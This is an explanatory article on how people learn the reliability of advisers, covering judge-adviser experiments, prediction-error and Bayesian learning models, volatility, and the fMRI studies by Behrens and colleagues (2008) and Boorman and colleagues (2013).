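# How people learn which advisers to trust

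## The problem of learning who is reliable

People take advice from doctors, colleagues, forecasters and computer programs, but they rarely know beforehand how often each is right. They have to learn this from the advice itself, what later turns out to be true, and what they already believed. Psychologists and neuroscientists model this learning with equations and test the models in the laboratory. In this research, an adviser is any person or system whose recommendation or prediction a decision-maker can use.

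Two forecasters each predict every morning whether a share price will rise or fall that day. After ten days, the first has been right seven times and the second five. Someone choosing which to follow on day eleven will presumably pick the first. That is the right choice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A person who tossed a coin every morning would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. And if the follower started out thinking every level of skill equally likely, there is still about a 19% chance that the second forecaster is better.

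### Why a track record is hard to read

An adviser who guesses by tossing a coin will sometimes be right by luck, which makes reliability hard to judge. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) describe this as a problem of assigning causal responsibility, in which the learner has to attribute good and bad results to ability rather than chance. Seeing more results helps, because a coin-tosser would get 70 or more out of 100 predictions right only about once in 25,000 attempts. But few people ever see 100 clear results from one adviser.

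People often get no feedback after receiving advice, meaning they don't find out what the correct answer was. For example, a patient who follows a doctor's advice and recovers does not learn what would have happened otherwise. People without feedback can still compare the advice with their own opinion, but agreement is a weak signal of an adviser's accuracy. In one experiment in *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's doctoral thesis, participants who were right about 71% of the time met one adviser who was right 80% of the time and another who was right 60% of the time. The better adviser would be expected to agree with them on 63% of trials and the worse one on 54%, a much smaller gap than the 20-point difference in accuracy.

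Advisers also change, or the world changes around them. Boorman and colleagues give the example of someone who picks winning stocks in a rising market but not in a falling one. Old results are then little help in judging the next piece of advice.

Advisers may also have motives other than accuracy. A salesman may know which product is best and recommend another. *Do we advise as one likes?* models a milder motive, in which advisers put extra value on advice that matches what the other person already thinks. Such advisers agree with their listeners more often than their own judgement warrants. This makes agreement a less useful sign of reliability, and it is the only sign people have when they get no feedback.

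### The adviser experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variants of one experiment, which psychologists call the judge-adviser system. On each trial, the participant (the judge) forms an opinion, receives advice, and makes a final decision. On some trials, the judge then sees the correct answer.

Jaquiery's chapter *General method* describes a typical version of the task. Two boxes of dots appear side by side for 300 milliseconds. The participant marks which box they think had more dots and how confident they are. An adviser, which is a computer program, then picks a box, and the participant can keep or change their answer. On feedback trials, the screen shows the correct box. The software continually adjusts the difficulty so that each participant's first answers are right about 71% of the time. In some blocks, the participant can also choose which of two advisers to hear.

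Because the experimenters program the advisers, they know each one's true accuracy and can compare it with what the participant comes to believe. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had participants judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers, one at a time, for 54 trials each. After each adviser's trials, they asked participants what percentage of the adviser's answers had been accurate. They also recorded how far each final answer had moved towards the advice. They measured the two separately because a person can judge an adviser correctly and still use the advice poorly.

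Boorman and colleagues used a simpler design in which participants bet for or against an adviser instead of revising their own answers. The adviser was about to predict whether a financial asset would go up or down, and participants won a dollar for a correct bet and lost one otherwise. The bet measures almost directly what the participant thinks of the adviser.

Jaquiery concedes that these tasks differ from ordinary life. People rarely ask for advice about dots or consult the same adviser dozens of times in half an hour. Participants may also be learning a simple association between a cue and a right answer rather than learning to trust an adviser.

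### Reliability, expertise, honesty, trust and reliance

Everyday speech runs several things together under "trust", and the experiments make sense only if they stay apart.

Reliability is the probability that an adviser's advice is correct in a given kind of task, regardless of what anyone believes about the adviser. Expertise is reliability that comes from ability rather than luck or honesty. Boorman and colleagues acknowledge that they use "expertise" loosely, to mean participants' beliefs about how well an adviser performs in one domain.

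Honesty is whether advisers report what they believe. Suppose an adviser answers questions with two possible answers and believes the right one 90% of the time, but reports that belief only 70% of the time and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The advice is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. An adviser who is always honest and believes the right answer 66% of the time is equally reliable, so a learner could not distinguish the two by how often they were right. The difference would matter if the first adviser no longer had a reason to lie, because their advice would then be correct 90% of the time.

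Stated trust is what people say about an adviser, and reliance is how far their decisions follow the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The two are still loosely related. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions with advice presented as coming from a language model. How often they took the advice correlated at 0.58 with the trust they reported afterwards, so stated trust accounted for about a third of the variation in advice-taking.

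Following advice does not prove that someone has learned anything about the adviser. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* lists other reasons for following it: the person may have worked out independently that the advised option is good, or may value complying with advice out of respect, reciprocity or a general belief that advisers are knowledgeable.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the adviser's actual reliability on the task at hand. Someone who trusts every adviser at 70% is not calibrated, even though that level happens to be exactly right for an adviser who is 70% reliable. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) says that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. An experimenter can test for this by changing the adviser's reliability and observing whether trust changes with it. Trust should also vary by task. *From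 Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers using AI tools, says that lawyers should know task by task where a tool is strong and where it is weak.

Even perfectly calibrated trust leads to some mistakes. Someone who always follows an adviser because they know the adviser is right 70% of the time will also follow the 30% of advice that is wrong. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" only for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice case by case, which is much harder. Many experimenters measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, so readers have to check which one a result describes.

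### Two rules for learning reliability

The simplest account of how an estimate of reliability changes is the prediction-error rule, which goes back to Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's work on conditioning in 1972. Write 1 for a correct piece of advice and 0 for a wrong one. The prediction error is the difference between what happened and what the learner expected, and the learning rate is the fraction of that error by which the learner changes the belief:

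new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

For example, a learner might start with an estimate of 0.50 for an adviser's reliability and a learning rate of 0.1. If the adviser's first piece of advice is right, the prediction error is 0.50 and the estimate rises to 0.55. If the next piece is wrong, the error is −0.55 and the estimate falls to 0.495.

The learning rate also determines how much older outcomes influence the learner's estimate. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, compare rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. At 0.9, the latest outcome makes up 90% of the estimate and the one before it 9%, so older outcomes have almost no effect. At 0.2, the latest three outcomes make up 20%, 16% and 13%, and the weights of earlier ones continue to shrink gradually.

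The alternative is to count. A Bayesian learner does not hold a single estimate but a whole distribution of belief over every possible reliability from 0 to 1, and revises it by the laws of probability. If all values are equally likely at the start, the arithmetic is very easy. After some number of correct and incorrect answers the belief is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters:

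belief = Beta(1 + number correct, 1 + number incorrect)

The first forecaster was right seven times out of ten, which gives Beta(8, 4). The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), here 8/12 or 0.67. Its variance is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), here 32/1872, so the standard deviation is about 0.13. The mean is slightly below the raw 70% because the flat starting belief still pulls it towards one half. The standard deviation measures how unsure the learner should be, and the prediction-error rule provides no such measure.

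Counting is itself a prediction-error rule, with a learning rate that shrinks with each outcome. After *n* outcomes, the next one moves the mean of the counting learner's belief by 1/(*n* + 3) of the prediction error.

| Outcomes seen | Mean belief when counting | Standard deviation | Learning rate for the next outcome, counting | Learning rate, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
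| 10, of which 7 correct | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 100, of which 70 correct | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the adviser's reliability never changes, counting outcomes works better than learning at a fixed rate. The first few outcomes move the belief a lot, as they should, and after a hundred outcomes one more mistake hardly changes it. With a fixed rate of 0.1, the estimate continues to fluctuate about as much as a plain average of the last 19 outcomes, however long the record.

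The same steadiness becomes a handicap if the adviser's reliability can change. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time for a hundred trials and then only 30% of the time. Twenty trials after the drop, the counting learner's estimate will still be around 0.63, while the fixed-rate learner's will on average have fallen to about 0.35. But a fixed-rate learner also does badly just after a sudden change. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates this with a made-up stock whose average price jumps overnight from $10 to $20, so the trader's predictions lag behind. The obvious remedy is a learning rate that rises when things are changing and falls when they are not, which the next section discusses.

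*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* compares the two rules as accounts of how people judge automated advice. In Boorman and colleagues' experiment, the advisers' true reliability stayed constant, so counting their correct and incorrect predictions was the best available strategy, and departures from it count as errors. The same departures might be sensible in a task where the advisers' reliability changes.

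### From an estimate to a choice

A belief about reliability is invisible. To test a learning rule, researchers need a second rule that links the belief to something the participant does, and the usual one is the softmax function. For a bet for or against an adviser, Boorman and colleagues write it as

probability of betting for the adviser = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (estimated reliability − 0.5)))

When the participant estimates the adviser's chance of being right at 0.5, they are equally likely to bet with or against the advice. Below 0.5 they tend to bet against it, since with two possible answers, an adviser who is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time. The parameter β describes how strongly choices depend on the estimate. At β = 0 the estimate has no effect, and at very high values the participant nearly always makes the bet it favors.

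The average β in Boorman and colleagues' best-fitting model was 4.45. With that value and an estimate of 0.67, a participant bets for the adviser 68% of the time. Someone interested only in the money would do so every time, because participants saw the result whichever way they bet and learned nothing extra by betting against the adviser. When someone chooses between two advisers, the difference between the two estimates replaces the difference from 0.5. The follower of the two forecasters, with estimates of 0.67 and 0.50, would again pick the first one 68% of the time.

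Researchers then search for the learning rate and the β that make the participant's actual sequence of choices most probable. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge stress that these parameters, which are typically single numbers for a whole session, differ from quantities such as the prediction error, which take a new value on every trial. Brain-imaging studies use the trial-by-trial quantities.

### Looking for the estimate in the brain

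Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which usually follow the activity of nerve cells with a delay of several seconds. It measures small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which pools the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, as Steinkamp, Chaker and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational parametric mapping of functional neuroimaging data*. In model-based fMRI, researchers fit a learning model to a participant's choices, use it to compute a quantity such as the prediction error on every trial, adjust that series for the delay in blood flow, and search the brain for voxels whose signal rises and falls with it. Quantities from one model often correlate with each other, as Erdeniz, Rohe and colleagues (2013) point out in *A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging*, so a region may seem to follow one when it really follows another.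 The link between blood oxygen and brain activity is also disputed. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich reported in *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (2025) that a stronger fMRI signal went with reduced brain activity in around 40% of cases, although the estimates of oxygen use behind that figure are noisy and vary widely between people. Finally, a match between model and signal is only a correlation. A region that follows the prediction error may compute it, receive it from elsewhere, or just respond to surprise. To find out whether learning depends on that region, researchers would have to disturb it and see whether the learning changes.

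## Learning from an adviser and from one's own rewards at the same time

People who take advice usually have other evidence as well. An investor who hears a forecast every morning has also watched the share price for months, and each day's closing price is evidence about both the share and the forecaster. In 2008 Timothy Behrens, Laurence Hunt, Mark Woolrich and Matthew Rushworth, neuroscientists at the University of Oxford, published *Associative learning of social value*, an experiment on learning from both sources at once. Associative learning is gradually learning that one thing predicts another, as when a rat learns that a light comes before food. They asked whether people learn about an adviser in the same way, with prediction errors and a learning rate, or whether social learning has its own mechanisms. Most researchers at the time held the second view, and often assumed that the two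 kinds of learning compete to control behaviour.

### The blue and green task

Participants lay in an fMRI scanner and chose on each trial between a blue and a green rectangle. Only one colour was correct, and picking it won the number of points shown on that rectangle. The points varied from trial to trial, so it sometimes made sense to pick the less likely colour if it was worth more. Before the choice, the screen showed which rectangle another person supposedly recommended. Afterwards, the participant saw which colour had been correct.

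The other person was a confederate, someone who works for the experimenters and poses as a fellow participant. The advice came from a computer. Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013) reused the task in *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*. In their version, the confederate and the participant went through the instructions together, then sat on opposite sides of a shield, with a visible network cable joining their computers. Participants heard that their partner was doing a different task and did not know which colour was correct. They also heard that the partner might have reasons to give helpful or unhelpful advice and that this could change, which made it believable that a good adviser would turn bad.

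In the 2008 experiment, about two dozen people completed 120 trials each. Blue was correct 75% of the time for the first 60 trials. For the last 60, the odds switched every 20 trials between green being correct 80% of the time and blue being correct 80% of the time. The adviser's accuracy changed on a different schedule. The advice was right 75% of the time for the first 30 trials, then switched every 10 trials between 80% wrong and 80% right. It was wrong 85% of the time for the last 50 trials, so going against it then was a better strategy than following it during the first 30.

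The schedules for the colours and the adviser had to be independent, because if the adviser had become unreliable just when the colours started switching, a brain signal that followed one change would also have followed the other. In the experiment, the colours were stable around trial 50 while the adviser was changing, and around trial 90 it was the other way round.

### One outcome, two updates

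The simplest model of the task has two prediction-error rules running side by side. One estimates V, the probability that blue is correct. The other estimates L, the probability that the adviser misleads by recommending the wrong colour, so the adviser's reliability is 1 − L. Each rule has its own learning rate:

new V = V + reward learning rate × (B − V)

new L = L + social learning rate × (M − L)

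B is 1 if blue was correct and 0 if green was. M is 1 if the advice was wrong and 0 if it was right.

Suppose a participant thinks blue has a 0.60 chance of being correct and the adviser a 0.20 chance of misleading. The adviser recommends green, and blue turns out to be correct. With a reward learning rate of 0.1, V rises by 0.1 × 0.40 to 0.64. With a social learning rate of 0.3, L rises by 0.3 × 0.80 to 0.44. The same starting beliefs give these results for all four possible trials:

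| Correct colour | Advice | Reward prediction error | Social prediction error | New V | New L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | +0.40 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Blue | Green | +0.40 | +0.80 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Green | Blue | −0.60 | +0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Green | Green | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Any value of one error can occur with any value of the other, so researchers can look for brain activity related to each separately. Whether the participant wins is separate from both errors. For example, someone who ignored the advice to pick green and won on blue also learned that the adviser had misled them.

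To choose, the participant has to combine the two estimates. If the adviser recommends green, Bayes' rule gives

probability of blue = V × L / (V × L + (1 − V) × (1 − L))

Before the trial in the example, with V at 0.60 and L at 0.20, advice to pick green would have lowered the probability of blue to 0.27. After the trial, with V at 0.64 and L at 0.44, the same advice leaves it at 0.58. If both colors offer equal points, a single misleading recommendation has therefore made blue the better bet despite the advice to pick green. Unequal points can still reverse the choice. If blue offers 30 points and green 70, blue is worth 0.58 × 30, or about 17 points on average, and green is worth 0.42 × 70, or about 29.

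### Why the learning rate should rise with volatility

The rates of 0.1 and 0.3 in the example are arbitrary. The best rate depends on volatility, which is how quickly the thing being learned about changes.

A higher learning rate helps a learner track changes in an adviser's reliability, but it makes the learner's estimate noisier when reliability is stable. Suppose the estimate has settled at 0.80 when the true figure drops to 0.20 for ten trials. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate will on average have fallen only to 0.56 by the end of those trials, so the learner would still be following an adviser who is wrong 80% of the time. With a rate of 0.3, it would have fallen to 0.22. If the advice instead stays right 75% of the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.18 at the higher rate and 0.07 at the lower one.

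A learner sees only outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising one means that something has changed or that the adviser was unlucky. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, a review, separates the two cases. It recommends faster learning when the underlying values change often, and slower learning when the values are stable but single outcomes are noisy, since each outcome is then less informative.

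A learner therefore needs to estimate volatility. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, had built a model that does this, using a version of the task with colours and points but no adviser. The model estimates three quantities at once. The first, *r*, is the probability that blue is correct. The second, *v*, is the volatility, which governs how far *r* is likely to move from one trial to the next. The third, *k*, governs how much *v* is likely to change, since a stable period can be followed by a volatile one.

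After every outcome, the model revises all three beliefs together. It first spreads out its belief about *r* to allow for a change since the last trial, widely if volatility seems high and hardly at all if it seems low. It then gives more weight to the combinations of *r*, *v* and *k* that made the observed colour likely:

new belief in (*r*, *v*, *k*) ∝ probability of the observed colour given *r* × belief in (*r*, *v*, *k*) after allowing for change

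The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The current belief already summarises all earlier outcomes, so the model does not need to store them.

This formula has no learning rate, but the model behaves as if it had one. A new outcome moves the average of the model's belief about *r* a long way when that belief is spread over many values, and very little when it is narrow. The belief also widens again after a run of surprising outcomes, unlike that of a learner who only counts outcomes.

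Behrens and colleagues show how a model's estimates shift when the environment changes. For the first 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. By the end of them, the model estimated with near certainty that *r*, the probability that blue is correct, was 0.75 and that the environment was stable. The researchers then lowered the true probability to 0.2. Fifteen trials later, the model's belief had two peaks, one for no change and one for a changing environment in which blue was now unlikely to be correct. After another 25 trials, the model had settled on a low value of *r*, but it still assigned a good chance to further changes, so it would react faster to the next one.

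In the 2007 study, 18 people did 120 trials in a stable phase and 170 in a volatile one, and half of them did the volatile phase first. The researchers fitted an ordinary prediction-error rule to each phase and found higher learning rates in the volatile one. When they analysed the model's choices in the same way, they got learning rates within one standard error of the human averages.

The Bayesian model also predicted people's choices slightly better than prediction-error rules with learning rates fitted to each person. Behrens and colleagues report that it predicted 87% of choices correctly without any adjustable learning rate, compared with 85% for a rule with one fitted rate per person and 86% for a rule with a separate rate for each phase. These figures are stronger evidence that people adjust to volatility than that they do it in the way this model describes.

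Later work supports the finding that people learn faster in volatile conditions. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports that 47 people had an average learning rate of 0.68 in a volatile condition, where the best possible rate was 0.75, and 0.03 in a stable one. People can evidently change their learning rate a lot when the conditions differ enough.

### How participants used the two sources

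For the 2008 experiment, the researchers ran the Bayesian model twice, once on the colours and once on the adviser's record. For every trial, this gave them one probability that blue was correct based on past colours alone and another based on the advice. They entered both probabilities into a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each one shifts the odds of a choice. Both affected participants' choices, and the two effects did not differ significantly.

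This shows that participants neither ignored the adviser nor simply obeyed. It is weaker evidence that they gave the adviser and their own rewards equal weight, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

In a later experiment, *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* fitted separate parameters for learning from advice and learning from the colours of cards. One parameter described how strongly volatility affected a person's predictions, and the other described how much volatility varied. Neither differed significantly between the two sources (p = 0.77 and p = 0.12). Each was also correlated between the sources across people (0.55 and 0.64), so someone whose learning about the cards was sensitive to volatility tended to learn about the adviser in the same way. These correlations would be expected if both kinds of learning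 used the same computation, but they could also arise because some people are more attentive than others.

In the equations they fitted to their version of the task, Brazil and colleagues assumed that everyone learned probabilities as the Bayesian model does, but let people differ in how much they used those probabilities. Each source has its own parameter γ, which replaces β in the softmax formula that converts the learned probability into the one the person acts on. When γ is zero, the source has no influence, and larger values push the probability towards 0 or 1. Suppose past colours give green a 0.3 chance, while an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends green. The two sources cancel out if γ is the same for both. If γ is 8 for advice and 4 for past colours, the person acts as though green had a 0.69 chance.

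The 36 women in that study differed in both parameters, and these differences were related to different personality traits. Those who described themselves as less anxious and better at charming and manipulating others used the advice less. However, the model assumes that everyone learns at the same speed, so a woman who learned slowly about the adviser could look like one who learned normally but disregarded the advice.

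### Where the brain signals appeared

If learning about the adviser is associative, activity somewhere in the brain should track a social prediction error. This error is large when a trusted adviser misleads and small when a known deceiver does. It is 0.80 if the participant had put the chance of being misled at 0.20 (L = 0.20), and 0.20 if L was 0.80. So a region that responds to misleading advice tracks this error only if its response is smaller the more the participant expected to be misled.

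The 2008 team found this pattern in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Both regions belong to the mentalizing network, which is often active when people think about others' minds. The team found reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, where earlier studies of reward learning had also found them.

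When participants chose, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked the value of the options as computed from both past colours and advice. This suggests that people learn from the two sources in parallel and combine what they have learned when they decide.

The third region was the anterior cingulate cortex, a band of tissue on the inner side of each hemisphere. In the 2007 study, activity there when people saw an outcome had correlated with the Bayesian model's estimate of volatility, and so with how much the outcome should influence later choices. In 2008 the researchers found that the volatility of the colours correlated with activity in the sulcus, the groove in this part of the cortex, and the volatility of the adviser with activity in the gyrus, the ridge beside it.

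Participants whose gyrus responded more strongly to the adviser's volatility were more influenced by advice, and those whose sulcus responded more strongly to the colours' volatility were more influenced by past colours. Similarly, the 2007 study had found that in the simpler task, people with a larger volatility signal in the anterior cingulate had higher learning rates, and the signal accounted for about 27% of the variation in those rates. These links are useful because a signal unrelated to behaviour could be a by-product. But they are imprecise. With 18 people, a correlation of that size is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

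### The gyrus and the sulcus

The anterior cingulate gyrus and sulcus are so close together that fMRI alone would be weak evidence for a theory that gives them different roles. *The Anterior Cingulate Gyrus and Social Cognition* (Apps, Rushworth and Chang, 2016) presents other kinds of evidence. Both regions receive input from dopamine neurons, but the gyrus has connections to the mentalizing network that the sulcus lacks. In macaques, damage to the gyrus, but not the sulcus, reduced the value that the animals placed on seeing other monkeys. Macaques with sulcus damage instead base each choice only on the latest outcome, as the 2007 paper mentions, as though their learning rate were fixed near 1.

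Recordings from single neurons are consistent with this. In one experiment that Apps and colleagues describe, monkeys could give rewards to another monkey or withhold them. Of the gyrus neurons that responded to anything in the task, about 60% signalled the other monkey's rewards. In the sulcus, about 70% of the neurons that responded to reward signalled only the recorded monkey's own rewards.

This makes a social role for the gyrus quite believable, but it is less clear that the role is the one proposed in 2008. None of these monkeys was learning how reliable an adviser was, and Apps and colleagues propose that the gyrus estimates how motivated others are and corrects that estimate when it proves wrong. Rushworth co-wrote both accounts, so they are better read as one group's developing view than as independent confirmation.

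Researchers also dispute whether the anterior cingulate tracks volatility itself. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner*, a modelling paper, cites later work in which activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate followed prediction errors in volatile periods rather than volatility. The two are easy to confuse because surprises are more common when things are changing. The 2007 team had tested for this by adding the prediction error, its size and eight other quantities to their analysis, and the volatility signal remained. The objection is serious but unsettled, and it applies as much to the gyrus signal for the adviser's volatility as to the sulcus signal for the colours' volatility.

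### What the title claims

"Associative learning of social value" is the claim that people can learn how far to trust an adviser using the same computations they use to learn how often a colour is rewarded, namely prediction errors and learning rates that depend on volatility. "Social value" here means how useful the advice is for predicting the right answer, not how much people like the adviser or how well they think of them.

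The experiment found largely separate brain regions for the two streams, which is consistent with both using the same computation. Participants may also have thought about the adviser's motives, but L would rise in the same way whether the adviser had become hostile or merely incompetent. Later models add an estimate of the adviser's changing intentions.

In a 2009 review, *The computation of social behavior*, Behrens, Hunt and Rushworth argued more broadly for extending the mathematical models of reward learning to social exchange. Earlier studies had identified one network of brain regions involved in reward and another involved in judging people's intentions, but had trouble establishing what each region did or how the networks were related. The models would help because researchers could use them to predict which quantity a particular region represents, then test that prediction in a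 well-controlled experiment.

By that standard the 2008 design lacked an important control, a condition in which participants got the same advice, on the same schedule, from something they believed to be a machine. The signals in the gyrus and the mentalizing network could therefore reflect learning about a person, or learning about any second source of information that is sometimes wrong. One study that Apps and colleagues cite gives some support to the first interpretation. In that study, part of the gyrus responded to the outcomes of another person's decisions but not to those of a computer's responses, though that part lay somewhat further back than in most other studies.

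The way the advice appeared on the screen creates a related problem. The coloured rectangles and their points were central to every trial, since participants had to pick a rectangle. The advice was only a frame around one of them, which participants could ignore and still play the game. The social source was therefore also the secondary one, and either fact may explain the difference between the two streams. An experiment could separate these explanations by making advice the main thing to learn from and past colours the side cue. Later drug studies have reinterpreted the 2008 result along these lines.

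## Judging expertise by agreement and by results

In 2013, Boorman and colleagues corrected both weaknesses of the 2008 design. In their betting task, participants mainly had to learn about the advisers, half of whom were presented as people and half as computer algorithms. Participants judged advisers partly by results and partly by whether a prediction matched their own expectations, although only the results should have counted in this task.

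### Betting on people and algorithms

Thirty-one people took part at the California Institute of Technology. The researchers excluded two who moved too much in the scanner, one because of an experimenter's mistake, and three whose bets showed no sign of learning. That left 25, aged 18 to 30.

Each participant did 220 trials. On 88 the screen showed a man's face, and on another 88 it showed an abstract image that stood for an algorithm. In both cases, the participant bet a dollar for or against that adviser's next prediction, then saw the prediction ("up" or "down"), and then saw how the asset had moved. On the other 44 trials, participants had no adviser and predicted the asset's movement themselves for the same stakes.

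Because the bet came before the prediction, participants could not use their own view of the asset to judge the prediction. They could rely only on their opinion of the adviser.

The advisers in the study were four people and four algorithms. *Assessing Others*, Caltech's account of the study, gives their accuracies as 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and these never changed. Three advisers appeared in each block of trials, for 14 or 15 trials each. Only the 40% and 60% advisers returned in a later block, so participants had about 29 trials to judge a 60% adviser but only about 15 to judge a 70% one. After 15 trials with a 70% adviser, even a learner who counts perfectly has a belief about the adviser's accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

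The asset's probability of rising drifted from trial to trial, in steps with a standard deviation of 0.07. Rises therefore tended to follow rises, and participants could use recent movements to guess the next one. The researchers told participants that the asset's behaviour changed over time, but not how. They also said that real people and algorithms programmed to track the asset had made the predictions in advance, that both groups varied in ability, and that the faces on the screen were not those of the actual forecasters.

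In fact, a fixed random process determined every prediction. A real person had entered the "human" choices in an earlier session, but the researchers had decided those choices beforehand. They also labeled the same record as a person's for half the participants and as an algorithm's for the other half. Any average difference in how participants treated the two advisers must therefore come from the label.

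### Four models of the learner

Boorman and colleagues compared four models of how participants might have formed their estimates. All four use Bayesian updating and the softmax rule, and each has one adjustable number per participant, β. They differ in what counts as evidence about the adviser.

| Model | What changes the estimate of the adviser | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Agreement with the participant's own view, then the result | 6,253 |
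| Pure evidence | The result only | 6,531 |
| Pure simulation | Agreement with the participant's own view only | 6,789 |
| Full | Results and asset movements, worked out jointly | 7,044 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how improbable a model makes the choices people made and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better. The penalty is the same for all four models, so their scores differ only because some fit the choices better than others.

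The pure evidence model is the counting rule described earlier. The learner changes the estimate only when the result appears, which is an outcome-based update. In the pure simulation model, the learner instead makes an agreement-based update as soon as the prediction appears. If the learner thinks the asset is more likely to rise and the adviser predicts a rise, the learner counts that as a good prediction, whatever the asset then does. In the sequential model, the learner makes both updates on every trial, one after the other.

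The full model, the most sophisticated, treats both the asset's predictability and the adviser's ability as unknown and uses Bayes' rule to estimate them together. It would be the best method if predictability and ability together determined how often the adviser was right.

The sequential model leads pure evidence by 278 points, or about 11 per participant, which is large by the usual conventions, but another model may still describe several of the 25 participants better. The absolute fit is also modest. The size of the penalties implies that the scores cover all 5,500 trials. If so, the sequential model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 0.58, compared with 0.56 for pure evidence and 0.50 for tossing a coin. A much higher figure would be unlikely because two-thirds of the trials with advisers involve accuracies of 40% or 60%.

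The researchers also tried versions of the models that use the prediction-error rule with a fixed learning rate. The best of these was again sequential, with a BIC of 6,446 and an average learning rate of 0.06. It fitted the choices slightly better than the Bayesian version, and its BIC was worse only because it needs a second adjustable number for each person. The comparison is therefore good evidence that participants used both agreement and results, but much weaker evidence that they counted rather than learned at a fixed rate. Boorman and colleagues say they make no strong claim for Bayesian updating.

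### Why only results should have counted

Each adviser had a fixed chance of being right on every trial, whatever the asset was doing. Suppose a participant's own opinions about the asset are right 60% of the time. The participant will then agree with 60% of an adviser's correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, whether the adviser is right 30% or 70% of the time. Once the result is known, agreement therefore gives no further information about how good the adviser is, and the pure evidence model is the best strategy.

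Before the result is known, agreement is weak evidence of an adviser's accuracy. A participant with a flat belief about that accuracy who is right 60% of the time should raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.53 when the adviser agrees. Once the result is known, it should replace that small revision. By this standard, the sequential learner raises the estimate too much, from 0.50 to 0.67, and wrongly keeps the revision in the tally after the result has made it redundant.

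### The sequential model on a single trial

The learner starts with a flat belief, Beta(1, 1), whose mean is 0.50. Agreement adds one to the first number, and disagreement adds one to the second. The result then adds one to the first number if the adviser was right, or one to the second if the adviser was wrong.

| Prediction | Belief when the prediction appears | Belief after the result | Final mean | Mean if only results count |
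|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and correct | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Disagreed and correct | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Agreed and incorrect | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Disagreed and incorrect | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A learner's judgment of an adviser's expertise ends up unchanged when the adviser correctly contradicts the learner, and also when the adviser shares the learner's mistake. The first result is odd, because the adviser has just told the learner something new.

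The sequential learner also becomes too sure too quickly, because it counts every trial as two observations. After 15 trials with an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the standard deviation of a learner's belief would be about 0.12 if it counted only results, compared with about 0.09 for the sequential learner.

### Where the estimate ends up

What happens over many trials follows from the model's equations, though it is a derivation and not something the experiment measured. Suppose that after *n* trials an adviser has been right *C* times and has agreed with the learner *G* times. The sequential learner's belief is then

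belief = Beta(1 + *C* + *G*, 1 + (*n* − *C*) + (*n* − *G*))

mean = (1 + *C* + *G*) / (2 + 2*n*)

As *n* grows, the ones and twos stop mattering and the mean approaches

estimate = (accuracy + rate of agreement) / 2

An adviser who is right 70% of the time and agrees with the learner half the time gets a rating of 60% if the learner gives agreement and results equal weight, or 65% if agreement gets a quarter of the weight. With equal weights, the rating would still settle, on average, at about 60% if the learner used a fixed learning rate of 0.06 instead of counting.

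How much harm this does depends on why the adviser agrees. In the experiment, the adviser's errors had nothing to do with the participant's, so agreement depended only on how accurate each of them was. If the learner's own opinions are right with probability *c* and the adviser's with probability *a*, the rate of agreement is *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), and the formula for the estimate simplifies to

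estimate = 0.5 + *c* × (*a* − 0.5)

The learner's rating of an adviser thus moves only a fraction *c* of the way from chance to the adviser's true accuracy. *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017) used a stock that drifted in the same way, and its participants predicted the stock correctly 55% of the time. Someone who always followed the best available estimate of the trend would have been right 60% of the time. A learner with that accuracy would rate the four advisers in the 2013 experiment at 38%, 44%, 56% and 62% instead of 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%.

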